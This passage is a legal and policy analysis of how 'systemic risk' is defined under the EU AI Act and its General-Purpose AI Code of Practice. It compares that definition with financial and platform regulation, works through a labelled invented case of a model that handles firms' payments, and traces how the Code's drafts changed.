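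The stricter half of the source reading, which excludes deployment, is harder to defend. The Code treats release strategies, human oversight and the number of users as potential sources of systemic risk, and none of these is a capability. Carey argues that the risks from these models arise largely from their interaction with society, which a test confined to the model would miss. If the reading is relaxed so that a capability need only be one cause among several, it excludes very little, because almost any harm a language model causes can be traced to its ability to produce language.

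The increase reading therefore fits the texts best, because it keeps all four specified risks without making the word "specific" redundant. But it means that identifying a risk depends on comparing the model with other models, which change over time.

### The moving frontier

Article 3(64) measures high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced models. In July 2025 these models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Newer models have since overtaken both.

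*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, shows how such a moving standard could work. It combines results from several benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It does this with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results that accounts for the most variation between models. The worked example uses four benchmarks, each with a result between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted sum of the four results minus 5.25, with weights of 3.27 for graduate-level science (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for difficult mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval).

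The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. If the reference is OpenAI's GPT-4o, the threshold is 0.99, and nine of the 33 models in the example reach it. Mistral Large falls just short at 0.94. If the reference were o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that scored 2.79, only two would qualify. The example is a proof of concept with known faults. For instance, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks near the bottom because it repeatedly reached its token limit before giving an answer.

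Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and accept that some models would then lose their status. They leave the choice of reference model to the authorities because they consider it a question of law, policy and risk. Their score measures general ability, so it cannot show whether a particular danger, such as help with biology, has increased.

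The fixed presumption at 10^25 FLOP slows this movement in the classification of models, because a model above that figure stays above it when a competitor releases something better. Risk identification has no similar threshold. If only three models can run a small firm's finances unsupervised, the resulting dangers may well be specific to the frontier. Two years later, fifty cheap models might do the same job. More firms would then be exposed and the total harm could be much greater, but the dangers would no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

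Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". They describe it mainly for models, which may lose their classification even though neither their risks nor the circumstances in which they are used have changed. They add that during a plateau, when several models are about equally good, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced. They also cite image models of modest ability, which people use to make fake nude pictures of others, as evidence that danger is not limited to the most advanced models.

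Abilities can spread through distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission counts the computing used for the larger model when it decides whether the smaller one is general-purpose. The classification rules therefore account for abilities passing between models, but the test for a systemic risk has no corresponding rule.

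The problem is smaller under the increase reading than under the exclusive one. Under the increase reading, a danger remains specific to the frontier as long as each new generation of models makes it significantly worse, even if older models also contribute to it. Help with writing a simple phishing email may no longer qualify, because a modest model can already write a convincing one and further progress may add little.

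There is also a reasonable argument for excluding such risks. If fifty other models can cause the same harm, restricting one may achieve little except to move its customers elsewhere. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain providers, for instance to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement. But they object to putting that limit in the definition of systemic risk, and propose that the Act state separately what a systemic risk is and which providers must deal with it.

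The four specified systemic risks stay on every signatory's list even if ordinary models catch up with the most capable ones. Other risks can stop being systemic when that happens, so a signatory that repeats its assessment may find that a risk it identified a year earlier no longer qualifies.

### Reach without capability

Under Article 3(65), a risk's impact on the market can result from the "reach" of models, which is different from their capabilities. A model can gain ten million users because it is free, or because a phone company installs it on every phone, without becoming more capable.

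*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, addresses this part of the definition. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Possible measures include access through user interfaces and through the connections by which other software calls a model, according to the editors' summary (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025). The study proposes a "reach trigger", under which a provider would report its reach figures if they exceeded a certain threshold, and the authorities would consider them when classifying the model.

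The study is concerned with risks, such as bias, that matter because models are widely used, "regardless of whether their capabilities are at the technological frontier". CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* makes the stronger claim that large-scale use alone could make a model that is not advanced harmful to society. This is plausible, but it fits badly with Article 3(65). A risk that arises from wide use alone may have the market impact the article requires and still not be specific to high-impact capabilities, which it also requires.

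Other parts of the law do take reach into account, including the designation route in Annex XIII. Recital 111 allows the thresholds for classifying models to reflect how many users a model may affect. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact", an alternative that Article 3(65) does not include.

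Because of this mismatch, the Commission could designate a popular model with middling capabilities because of its reach. The provider would then have to assess systemic risks, which are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities that its model may not have. On a strict reading of "specific to", the provider could accept the designation and report that it had found no systemic risks. EU courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect, which counts in favour of a looser reading. Hacker and colleagues, however, read the current law as making high-impact capabilities necessary for systemic risk, which is partly why they want the definition changed.

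A more modest solution is to treat capability as the source of the danger and reach as what determines its scale. For example, a model's unusual skill at persuasion could be the source of a risk, and its hundred million users could be the reason the risk affects the whole market. This explains the wording, but it works only where capability and reach can be separated. Often they cannot, because people adopt a model and stop checking its work because it is so capable.

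### An invented case: one flaw in many firms

This case and its figures are invented. Brenta is one of the most capable models on the market, and its provider has signed the Code. Forty European software companies have built it into their accounting programs. Through these programs, 20,000 firms let Brenta read invoices and schedule payments without a clerk checking them.

The provider's risk team lists a shared flaw as a candidate. After an update, Brenta might mistake genuine invoices for duplicates and hold back the payments. Every firm would have the flaw on the same day. The team assumes it would take a week to discover, during which each firm would hold back an average of €30,000, or €600 million in total. Emergency loans and lost orders would cost the suppliers €48 million. Another 300 small suppliers would go bankrupt, with average losses of €400,000, or €120 million together. The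 total loss would be €168 million. The team puts the chance of such a flaw at 2% a year, so the expected loss is €3.36 million a year.

Hacker and colleagues would recognise the pattern. They describe a "single-model" systemic risk, in which one model supports hundreds of applications and a single fault disrupts them all at once. The Code's characteristics give a less certain answer:

| Characteristic | The shared flaw in Brenta |
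|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Depends on the reading |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Probably: the loss is tiny beside the Union's economy, but it affects 20,000 firms and their suppliers |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Yes: 40 software companies pass the flaw on to their customers |
| Capability-dependent | Unclear: a better model makes fewer mistakes, but firms supervise it less |
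| Reach-dependent | Yes: losses rise with the number of firms |
| High velocity | Yes: the flaw arrives everywhere in a day and does its damage within a week |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes: unpaid suppliers may fail to pay their own suppliers |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Partly: firms can make late payments, but many of the bankruptcies are final |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes: one update by one company causes all the losses |

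Four of the six contributing characteristics clearly apply to the risk, and a fifth applies in part. These do not make the risk systemic if it is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

On the exclusive reading, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a weaker model could confuse the same invoices, and so could conventional accounting software with a bug. The provider would reject the candidate risk and have no further duty under the Code to analyse it.

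The increase reading requires comparing Brenta with a weaker model. Suppose the weaker model is three times as likely to develop such a flaw, with a 6% chance each year, but only 2,000 firms trust it to make payments unsupervised. A failure would then cost €16.8 million, for an expected loss of about €1 million a year. Brenta's expected loss of €3.36 million is more than three times as high, so the risk passes. If the team instead assumes that both models have the same 20,000 customers, the weaker model's expected loss is €10.08 million, three times Brenta's, and the risk fails. Brenta poses the greater danger in practice because it makes fewer mistakes, so more firms let it make payments without checking them.

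The provider could argue that the test concerns capabilities, so the comparison should keep the number of customers the same. Otherwise a successful advertising campaign could turn an ordinary fault into a systemic risk. A critic could reply that firms handed their payments to Brenta because it was good at the job, which makes the 20,000 customers a result of its capabilities. Evidence about why the firms adopted Brenta could help settle this. The critic would have the better case if most of them had tried weaker models and gone back to human clerks, while the provider would have the better case if the software companies had simply included Brenta in their programs for free.

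On the source reading, whether the candidate qualifies depends on what counts as the cause. Reading documents and acting on them without supervision is a capability, and the Code lists autonomous operation as one. A tendency to misread invoices is closer to poor reliability, which the Code lists among a model's propensities. The absence of a clerk is part of how the model is deployed. The candidate would probably fail if deployment were excluded as a cause, but it would pass if a capability only had to be one of several causes.

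A smaller question is whom the market test should count. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 business users, and Brenta has twice that number. This presumption helps to classify models but does not decide whether a particular risk is significant. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact directly with a model, so their measure would include the firms' accountants but not the suppliers, who bear the losses.

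Two years later in this example, Brenta has 50,000 customers, and a shared flaw would cost €420 million. At the same 2% chance, the expected loss is €8.4 million a year, two and a half times what it was. A cheap model well below the frontier now has as many customers as Brenta and the same chance of a flaw. Frontier capabilities therefore no longer make the risk greater, so on the increase reading the risk is no longer systemic, even though the expected loss from Brenta alone has grown.

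## What the criteria owe to financial and platform regulation

The firms in the Brenta case all depend on one supplier, and bank supervisors have worried about that sort of dependence for decades. The term "systemic risk" comes from their field. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU wrote it into financial law, then into the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, and then into the AI Act. In finance, the term refers to the danger that a whole system stops working, whereas the AI Act ties it to what the most advanced models can do.

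### Finance: a danger to the whole system

An early draft of the paper by Hacker and colleagues traces the entry of "systemic risk" into policy to 1990, when a committee led by Alexandre Lamfalussy set minimum standards for schemes that let banks in different countries offset what they owe each other. After 2008 the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), a body of central bankers and supervisors that monitors the financial system as a whole. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, which set up the board, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. A 2019 amendment made clear that the damage to the real economy may fall on a single member state.

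Contagion is the spread of distress from one institution to another. In a hypothetical example, three banks each have €5 million of capital to absorb losses. Bank A loses €8 million on property loans and fails. It repays only €4 million of the €10 million it owes Bank B, so B loses €6 million and fails too. B then repays only €4 million of the €10 million it owes Bank C, and C also fails. C never lent to a property developer, and an inspector who looked only at its loans to customers would have found nothing wrong. If A had instead borrowed the €10 million in equal parts from ten banks, each would have lost €600,000 and survived.

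The regulation takes its main criteria from the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) wrote it for the G20 governments. The guidance has three key criteria:

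- **Size** is the volume of financial services that an institution or market provides.
- **Substitutability** is the extent to which others could provide the same services if it failed.
- **Interconnectedness** covers its links with the rest of the system, such as the debts between the three banks.

The guidance also lists "contributing factors", which mostly measure how fragile an institution is. They include heavy borrowing, assets that are hard to sell quickly, and complexity. The guidance also warns that small institutions can matter collectively when they have similar business models and so get into trouble at the same time.

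Under the guidance, even a very large harm is not a systemic event unless it also disrupts some financial service, such as lending. A collapse in house prices that leads families to cut their spending would not qualify on that basis alone, even if it badly damaged the economy.

The guidance leaves much to judgement. It reports that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance. It suggests grading institutions from A to E on each criterion, and raises the concern that firms would game criteria that were too precise.

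### How supervisors score a bank

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, later turned these ideas into a calculation. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, five categories count equally and draw on thirteen indicators:

| Category | Weight | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures (20%) |
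| Cross-border activity | 20% | Claims abroad and liabilities abroad (10% each) |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Assets and liabilities within the financial system, and securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | 20% | Assets held for clients and payments handled (6.67% each); securities underwritten and trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | 20% | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

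For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for all banks in a large sample and multiplies the result by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total therefore scores 300 basis points. Each category's score combines the scores of its indicators, and the final score is the average of the five category scores. Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 100 for cross-border activity, 150 for interconnectedness, 250 for substitutability and 50 for complexity. Its average is 150, which is above the cutoff of 130, so it counts as systemically important.

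Supervisors can add a bank that falls below the cutoff, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also adjusts the method when it gives odd results. It capped the substitutability score at 500 after finding that this category counted for more than intended at banks that dominate payments or the safekeeping of securities. Further technical amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023).

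The bank score measures the damage a bank's failure would do but not how likely the failure is, which the AI Act's definition of risk includes. The score is also relative, a little like the AI Act's moving frontier, so no bank's score would change if every bank doubled in size. But a bank cannot leave the list merely because a rival develops a more advanced product.

The results feed into an annual list. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) had 29 banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). JPMorgan ranks highest and must hold an extra capital buffer of 2.5%.

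### Platforms: a danger from a very large service

The Digital Services Act uses the term "systemic risk" without defining it. Under Article 33, its special duties apply to providers of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designates these services.

Under Article 34, each provider must identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. It does this at least once a year, and also before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover four categories:

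- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Providers must also consider how their own systems, including the algorithms that recommend content, influence these risks. Under Recital 79, they should weigh the severity and probability of each risk, considering, for example, whether the harm could affect many people, whether it might be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. A false rumour that a polling station has closed may reach only one town, but people who stay home because of it cannot vote the next day. Recital 80 adds a concern with "rapid and wide" spread, which Hacker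 and colleagues treat as the framework for analysing these factors.

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation, for example through changes to recommendation algorithms, content moderation or advertising. Under the same article, a board of national regulators works with the Commission to publish an annual report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. A platform that missed a risk can at least learn from this report what other platforms have reported.

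The Digital Services Act had already moved away from the financial concept of systemic risk. Under the Act, a platform's risk can be systemic because the service is so large, even if its failure would not bring down other companies. Critics of the law, as Hacker and colleagues summarise them, ask whether the system a provider is supposed to assess is the whole platform, one algorithm, the advertising system or the wider digital environment. A bank supervisor would not need to ask which system is meant.

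### The three regimes side by side

| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is systemic | The institution or market, because of what its failure would do to the system | The risk, where it stems from a very large service | Both the model, which brings the duties, and the risk, which the provider must assess |
| Who identifies it | Public authorities | The Commission designates the service; its provider identifies the risks | The provider notifies the model or the Commission designates it; the provider identifies the risks |
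| By what measure | For banks, thirteen weighted indicators, a cutoff and some judgement | 45 million users for the service; severity and probability for the risks | Capabilities, with compute as a proxy, for the model; nine unweighted characteristics for the risks |
| Whether the list is open | Yes: the ESRB can name any risk to the system | Yes, beyond four compulsory categories | Yes, beyond the four specified systemic risks |

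Finance is the exception in the second row. Banks supply figures about themselves, but authorities decide which banks are systemic, and the ESRB has the express task of "identifying and prioritising systemic risks". It can issue warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. Finance therefore has an institution for the kind of scanning that the Code's chairs found missing at the AI Office, while the Code mostly leaves this work to the companies.

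The Code's nine characteristics have counterparts in the older regimes to very different degrees:

| The Code's characteristic | Finance | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | None | None |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Close: serious consequences for the internal market | None |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Partial: contagion between institutions | Partial: spread among users |
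| Capability-dependent | None | None |
| Reach-dependent | Close: size | Close: the user threshold and the number of people affected |
| High velocity | Partial: heavy borrowing can force rapid sales | Close: "rapid and wide" spread |
| Compounding or cascading | Close: interconnectedness | Partial: amplification of illegal content |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Not among the main criteria | Close: recital 79 |
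| Asymmetric impact | Partial: one failure can hurt many institutions | None |

The two features with no counterpart in financial or platform regulation both concern capability. Specificity to high-impact capabilities is by far the more important, because the Code treats it as essential. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires a platform with 45 million users to assess its systemic risks even if its technology is ten years old. Hacker and colleagues make this point in calling that law more future-proof than the AI Act.

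Hacker and colleagues illustrate the difference with the false information that models produce when they "hallucinate". If a very large search engine used a model that invented statements about election candidates, the risk would fall under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. Under the AI Act, a fall in hallucinations as models advance counts against treating the risk as systemic. In a study that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 40% of cases and the more advanced GPT-4 in 29%. They see only one narrow counterargument, that better models make falsehoods more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them.

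None of the Code's nine characteristics concerns substitutability, one of finance's three main criteria. In the Brenta case, it would matter greatly whether the 20,000 firms could switch to another model within an hour or would have to stop paying invoices for a week, yet the provider could complete the whole table without considering this question.

### How the term entered the AI Act

In autumn 2023, the Parliament and the Council were still arguing over "foundation models", then the usual name for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Parliament had wanted rules for all of them but gave this up in favour of tiered rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, presented a draft on 5 November under which providers of the most powerful models would assess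 their systemic risks. Negotiators disagreed about how to tell which models were the most powerful.

The Spanish proposal applied its stricter rules to "high-impact" models. Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed this tiered approach. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The Commission then offered a compromise that combined tiers with codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing judged in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the compromise weakened the regulation overall.

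Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December that made systemic risk a new category in the AI Act. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, writes that the agreement drew on the Parliament for substance, the Council for structure, and elements of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Markets Act is the EU's competition-style law for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers".

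The AI Act closely matches EU platform law in some of its wording and in one figure, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and supports this account of borrowing. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security and public health. Article 3(65) of the AI Act refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on much the same interests. The figure of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII of the AI Act is also part of the Digital Markets Act's test for gatekeepers.

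Recital 118 of the AI Act explicitly links the Act to the Digital Services Act. A provider that embeds a model in a very large platform or search engine is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties through its risk management under the Digital Services Act. The presumption ends if "significant systemic risks" that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge and are identified in the model. A company such as Google, which has both models and a very large search engine, therefore has a further reason not to look closely for such risks.

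There is much less evidence that the criteria borrow from financial regulation. Kutterer's account of what the agreement was modelled on does not include financial law. The reference to the Union market resembles the ESRB's definition, but Hacker and colleagues trace it to the AI Act's legal basis in the internal market and its roots in product safety law. Their explanation is incomplete, because the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis but no such condition.

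The Code divides characteristics into essential and contributing ones, much as the 2009 guidance separates key criteria from contributing factors. This is weak evidence of borrowing, since main and supporting criteria are an obvious way to organise any test. The tests also differ in that a bank can be systemic if it scores high on size and low on interconnectedness, whereas a risk under the Code must have all three essential characteristics. The Code's criteria of speed, cascades and irreversibility could have come from finance, from the Digital Services Act's recitals or from the general study of disasters.

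The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities seems to come from the negotiations over the Act. In the Spanish draft, "high-impact" described the models that would have stricter duties, one of which was to assess systemic risks. In the final Act, the same term is part of the definition of systemic risk. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that a compromise over how many companies to regulate narrowed the risks those companies have to look for. This fits Hacker and colleagues' complaint that the Act confuses the concept of systemic risk with the choice of models to cover.

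### The dispute over the transplant

The more serious criticism of the AI Act is that it took the term "systemic risk" from finance but left out the idea of interdependence. Hacker and colleagues argue that a definition based on the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of finance research on how the parts of a system affect one another. They cite a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott, which says that systemic risk concerns the breakdown of an entire system rather than of its parts.

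Their category of "multi-model" risk shows what the AI Act can miss. Suppose that five lenders use five different models, none of them near the frontier and all trained on similar data. In the same week, all five models misread the same economic signal and advise the lenders to stop lending to small builders. The 2009 guidance covers this case as a cluster of institutions that are individually small but fail together. The AI Act doesn't cover it, because no model in the group is among the most advanced. Even if one were, its provider would have to assess only the risks of its own model, whose share of the damage might look modest.

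The International Risk Governance Center's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018), which covers technical and ecological systems but not purely financial risks, helps explain this difficulty. Drawing on the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, it says that people underestimate systemic risks partly because everyone is responsible for a piece of the system and nobody has the legitimacy to act on all of it. Giving each provider a separate duty does not remove that problem.

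Finance also applies its rules to one institution at a time, so the objection to the AI Act cannot be only that it regulates individual companies. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) say in *The systemic importance of financial institutions* that supervisors should calibrate their tools for the system as a whole and then apply them to each institution according to its share of the total risk. The AI Act applies rules to each provider, but its provisions on systemic risk contain no method for measuring the combined risk from all models and dividing it among providers.

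The reply is that AI needed a different concept of systemic risk from the one used in finance. A financial system supplies credit, payments and other services, and supervisors can tell when it stops doing so. AI models do not together form an equivalent system. Hacker and colleagues report that Kutterer and others see the AI Act's "systemic risk" label more as a precaution under uncertainty than as a response to known threats to the stability of such a system.

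Some of the worst dangers do not involve contagion. A model that helped one group make a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths even if no other model, company or market failed. A strict test of interdependence might exclude that case, or force a company to invent a cascade to include it. A provider can also test whether its model gives dangerous help with biology, but it has little chance of modelling the whole economy.

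This is a good reason not to make interdependence a condition, but it does not explain why specificity to the frontier should be one. The Digital Services Act requires neither, which also makes it an awkward example for the critics. Hacker and colleagues prefer it to the AI Act, but its advantage is that it is broader, not that it attends more closely to how systems fail. The critics also overstate the precision of financial regulation when they credit it with "precise technical definitions". The Basel formula is precise, but the guidance behind it relies heavily on judgement.

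The Code still partly covers interdependence. It lists cascading harm as a contributing characteristic and interaction between models as a possible source of risk. A signatory could go further and borrow two questions from finance: whether customers have a substitute, and which other models would fail at the same time. It could ask its own customers the first question, but to answer the second it would need to know how its competitors trained their models and who uses them. Bank supervisors get comparable information by collecting data from every bank in their sample.

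## What the drafts show about the duty's intended reach

The December 2024 draft of the Code mentioned the sort of dependence that worries bank supervisors. Signatories would have considered the risk that many systems fail together because they rely on the same few models. This example was gone by March 2025 and is not in the final list of July 2025.

The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote three drafts before the final text and invited comments on each. The duty to look for further risks changed from each version to the next. These changes help show how far the drafters meant the search to go, but they show much less about what the law requires.

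### From permission to a compulsory search

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), published on 14 November 2024, would have committed signatories to identifying systemic risks "continuously and thoroughly". But its detailed provisions required them only to use the six risks on the main list, adding that they "may consider" others. A company that considered only those six could have argued that it had met the draft's requirements.

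The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed five weeks later and was inconsistent about how firmly it bound signatories to consider a second group of risks. In the section listing the risks, signatories "commit to considering" this group, but the commitment on risk identification only "invited" them to draw from it. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* contrasted "commit to considering" with "commit to treating", the wording used for the main list. It found the practical effect of the difference unclear and criticized the draft for giving providers no guidance on what considering a risk involved.

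In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used firmer wording. Signatories "shall additionally select" other systemic risks, but only if they could reasonably foresee the model posing them and the risks were specific to its high-impact capabilities. The draft now headed the secondary list "for potential consideration", and signatories would consult it "as appropriate".

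The final text replaced "select" with "identify" and put a compulsory list of candidates before the decision.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks on the main list | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Verb for further risks | "may identify", "may consider" | "commit to considering", but also "encouraged" and "invited" | "shall additionally select", with conditions | "identify", after listing and analysing |
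| Status of the secondary list | Examples a signatory may think about | Unclear | "For potential consideration" | Examples signatories "will draw upon" |
| Characteristics | Eight neutral dimensions | Ten considerations | Six considerations | Three essential, six contributing |
| Discrimination | Main list | Main list | Secondary list | Secondary list |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Secondary list |

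Suppose a provider's staff worry that a government could use their model to replace officials who might refuse unlawful orders. The November draft would have let them ignore this possibility. The December draft would have required, or perhaps only invited, them to consider it as a risk to democratic processes. The March draft would have required them to select it if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities. The final text requires them to list it if it could be systemic, but lets them reject it afterwards.

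### What moved between the lists

Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the main list in the first two drafts. In the December draft it covered biased models in high-stakes automated decisions, and bias that passes from a model into many products. The drafters moved non-discrimination to the secondary list in March, and it stayed there.

Automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of other models, also lost its separate place on the main list, but signatories still had to assess it because the drafters merged it into loss of control. In November the drafters asked how to deal with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and in December they added both to the secondary list.

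Harmful manipulation stayed on the main list but became narrower. In the November draft it included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". These harms could build up as millions of people receive similar answers, even if nobody set out to manipulate them. The March draft instead described the targeted distortion of people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. Signatories could still list the older examples as risks to society, but they would have to identify them themselves.

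Discrimination was the only risk to fundamental rights that the drafters ever put on the main list in its own right. They treated privacy as secondary from the start. By March they had also dropped surveillance and human agency, which they had named among the other risks in both earlier drafts.

None of the lists in the three drafts names the concentration of power. They mention "power-seeking", but as a tendency of models, which is different from people using a model to gain power over others. The final Code names the concentration of power as a risk to society. Unlike the second and third drafts, it has no notes explaining what changed, so the reason for the addition is unclear. Still, adding the example so late suggests that the drafters wanted companies to think about it.

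### Criteria that favoured familiar risks

The first draft, from November, had no test for deciding whether a risk was systemic and asked readers to suggest one. It described risks along eight dimensions: origin, the actors behind the risk, their intent, novelty, the balance between probability and severity, speed, visibility, and the course of events. A risk could be described as "gradual" or "sudden", for example, but neither description made it more systemic.

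The second draft replaced these dimensions with considerations that could only strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. High velocity, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact were all considerations of this kind, and all four remain in the final Code. Because high velocity now counted, slow harms were at a disadvantage that they had not had in the November draft.

The December draft also listed three practical considerations: whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk, whether the provider could assess it or develop a method for doing so, and whether existing work had shown that at least part of it could be assessed. A new kind of risk would probably lack both the recognition and the existing work. These considerations suited the choice of a main list, but the drafters also encouraged signatories to use them in their own search for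 risks, which would have discouraged them from identifying unfamiliar ones.

The drafters removed the practical considerations in March, explaining that these could change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. Their removal is some of the better evidence in the drafts that the search should reach new kinds of risk. A signatory that rejects a candidate risk because no established test exists would be relying on a criterion that the drafters had included and then removed.

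The final text added the condition from Article 3(65) that a risk can spread at scale across the value chain, which was missing from the criteria in the December and March drafts. It also added two contributing characteristics, dependence on capability and dependence on reach. These changes made reach more prominent, but a risk still had to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The drafters also dropped a numerical target that might have made the search for other risks harder to neglect. The December draft included a possible target for larger companies to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, which includes open-ended testing for risks nobody has identified. The third draft contained no numerical performance targets. The drafters noted that several of the earlier targets were easy to game, and a company could have met this one by relabelling work it already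 did.

### The dispute over optional risks

The chairs explained in notes to the third draft that they had "sharpened" the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that some of the risks they removed were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They kept the secondary list to avoid locking in "an inappropriately small set" of risks at a time of high uncertainty.

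The same notes describe further risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Under the measure itself, however, signatories "shall" select any that meet the conditions. Critics who called the risks optional were overstating the text, but the chairs' own explanation supported them. Kroet reported for Euronews that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, saw the draft as confirming fears that assessing the most serious rights risks "would remain optional".

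CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft applied a test for advanced capabilities twice. A model already had to qualify as one with systemic risk, and then each risk had to be tied to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT also noted that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a kind of harm it had never had to look for.

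CDT's reply to the chairs' argument from other laws is persuasive. A developer without a very large platform or search engine does not have to carry out the Digital Services Act's risk assessments. The AI Act's rules on systems often do not apply to a product built on a powerful model, because the product may not be high-risk. Where they do apply, the product's maker may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model. The chairs' argument has since become weaker, because the 2026 amendments postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems.

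CDT also challenged the factual premise. It cited research in which larger models became better at understanding African-American English but more prejudiced against it. If that pattern holds for today's models, discrimination can grow with capability and would satisfy the increase reading of "specific to". The research is from 2024 or earlier, so a signatory would need to test its own model to find out whether it does. CDT also wrongly claimed that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, when they were on the secondary list.

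*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from organisations including CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, complained more broadly that the draft had replaced "risk investigation and discovery" with an optional selection of risks by the companies. It warned that independent assessors would then examine only the risks a provider had chosen. It also asked for fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to be included in the list of systemic risks. The final Code put all three among its examples for the search for other risks and left the four specified risks unchanged.

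Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested, as did a former minister who had represented the Spanish Council presidency. They argued in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, that capabilities help determine which models the duties apply to and should not also limit which risks count. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, told Fortune (2025) that the letter was strongly worded on the law's scope and that the drafters would keep talking to everyone involved.

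The negotiators' reading would solve the problem of the popular model with moderate capabilities. But it fits poorly with the text they agreed, because the words "specific to" in Article 3(65) would then have almost no effect.

It is harder to establish what providers wanted. The third draft reports 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, but its notes usually attribute requests to "stakeholders" without separating companies from campaigners. Stakeholders asked for clarity about the scope of risk identification, and the chairs replied that they wanted a "practical and feasible" process. The reply does not prove that companies asked for a closed list of testable risks, though a company that preferred one would have welcomed the reply.

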